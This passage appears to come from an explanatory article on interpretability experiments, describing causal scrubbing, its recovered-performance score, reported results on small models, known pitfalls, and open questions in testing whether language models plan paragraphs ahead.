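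Comparing the four cells also takes many texts, because the result is a difference between two differences. In the worst case, detecting a 10-point difference in topic match requires about 780 independent texts per cell, and a 20-point difference about 196. The 63-point difference in the earlier example would need far fewer.

### Causal scrubbing as a stricter test

*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) describes a more demanding method. The experimenter states a precise hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information each part contributes. A program then simultaneously makes all the activation replacements that should be harmless under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

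One hypothesis about paragraphs might be that the state at the break matters only through the next paragraph's topic, and that later tokens get the topic only from there. To test it, the program would replace the break's state with the state from a random text whose next paragraph has the same topic. It would also give later tokens the prompt activations from an unrelated text. The score is the share of performance that survives:

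share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L is the prediction loss, and L_shuffled is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score near 100% would support the hypothesis. If the model took the topic from the prompt instead, its predictions would fit the unrelated text and the score would be low.

This is stricter than showing that one patch has an effect, because the hypothesis has to account for nearly all of the performance. It also uses only activations from real inputs. Redwood Research prefers this to inserting zeros or averages, which can put a model in states it does not normally reach. Combinations of real activations can still be unusual, though. Ma and Rui suggest using causal scrubbing to test whether Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme at the newline when nobody interferes.

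Redwood Research tested the method on a small model that had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. A broad hypothesis about one part of the mechanism recovered 88% of performance, and a detailed hypothesis covering all of it recovered 72%. In another small model, the researchers studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual simple account recovered 35% of performance, and a version that allowed information to flow along additional paths recovered 86%.

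It is unclear how good such a score is. One of the researchers later commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 72% could mean that a hypothesis omits only small details, or that it misses an important mechanism.

A false hypothesis can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with two bits as input, where the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ. Suppose the model always outputs the first bit, so it is right for half the inputs. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. The program keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, so the model's output becomes random and is still right half the time. Some answers get better and others worse, but the average loss stays the same, so the false hypothesis passes.

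Such cancellation is most likely when a model performs poorly on the task. This is a concern for prose, where even good models have high prediction loss because many next words are acceptable. The article recommends looking at the loss on individual samples instead of the average.

The method also cannot separate properties that always occur together in the data. If every text about kidney disease has a clinical tone, the experimenter cannot tell whether the break stores the topic or the tone. The method also needs pairs of texts that match exactly on the proposed plan. Fewer texts match as the plan gets more detailed, so the most specific hypotheses are the hardest to test.

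### Questions the design would leave open

If a plan is spread over many tokens, erasure at the break removes only part of it. For example, tokens in the paragraph about cleaning may already have copied "kidney disease" from the prompt. The last row of the four-cell table would be a sign of this. The experimenter could extend the erasure and the block to the first paragraph, but this would also remove information the model needs to continue coherently, making any loss of quality harder to attribute to the plan.

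The design also tests only the part of a plan that the decoder can find. The TAE ParaScope recovers subjects well but details badly. If the model stores the order of an argument in a way that doesn't affect the 32 numbers, erasure could leave the most useful part of the plan in place. Fresh decoders trained to predict the same 32 numbers cannot detect this failure. Replacing the break's whole vector would also replace the part that erasure missed, but it would change everything else stored there too.

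Later layers could still compensate for an edit, and the edit could still produce unnatural states. Either would distort the results, although erasing at every layer and using swapped plans reduce both risks. A model may also choose a paragraph's direction only after writing its first sentence. An experiment at the paragraph break would miss that choice, even if it had a large effect on quality.
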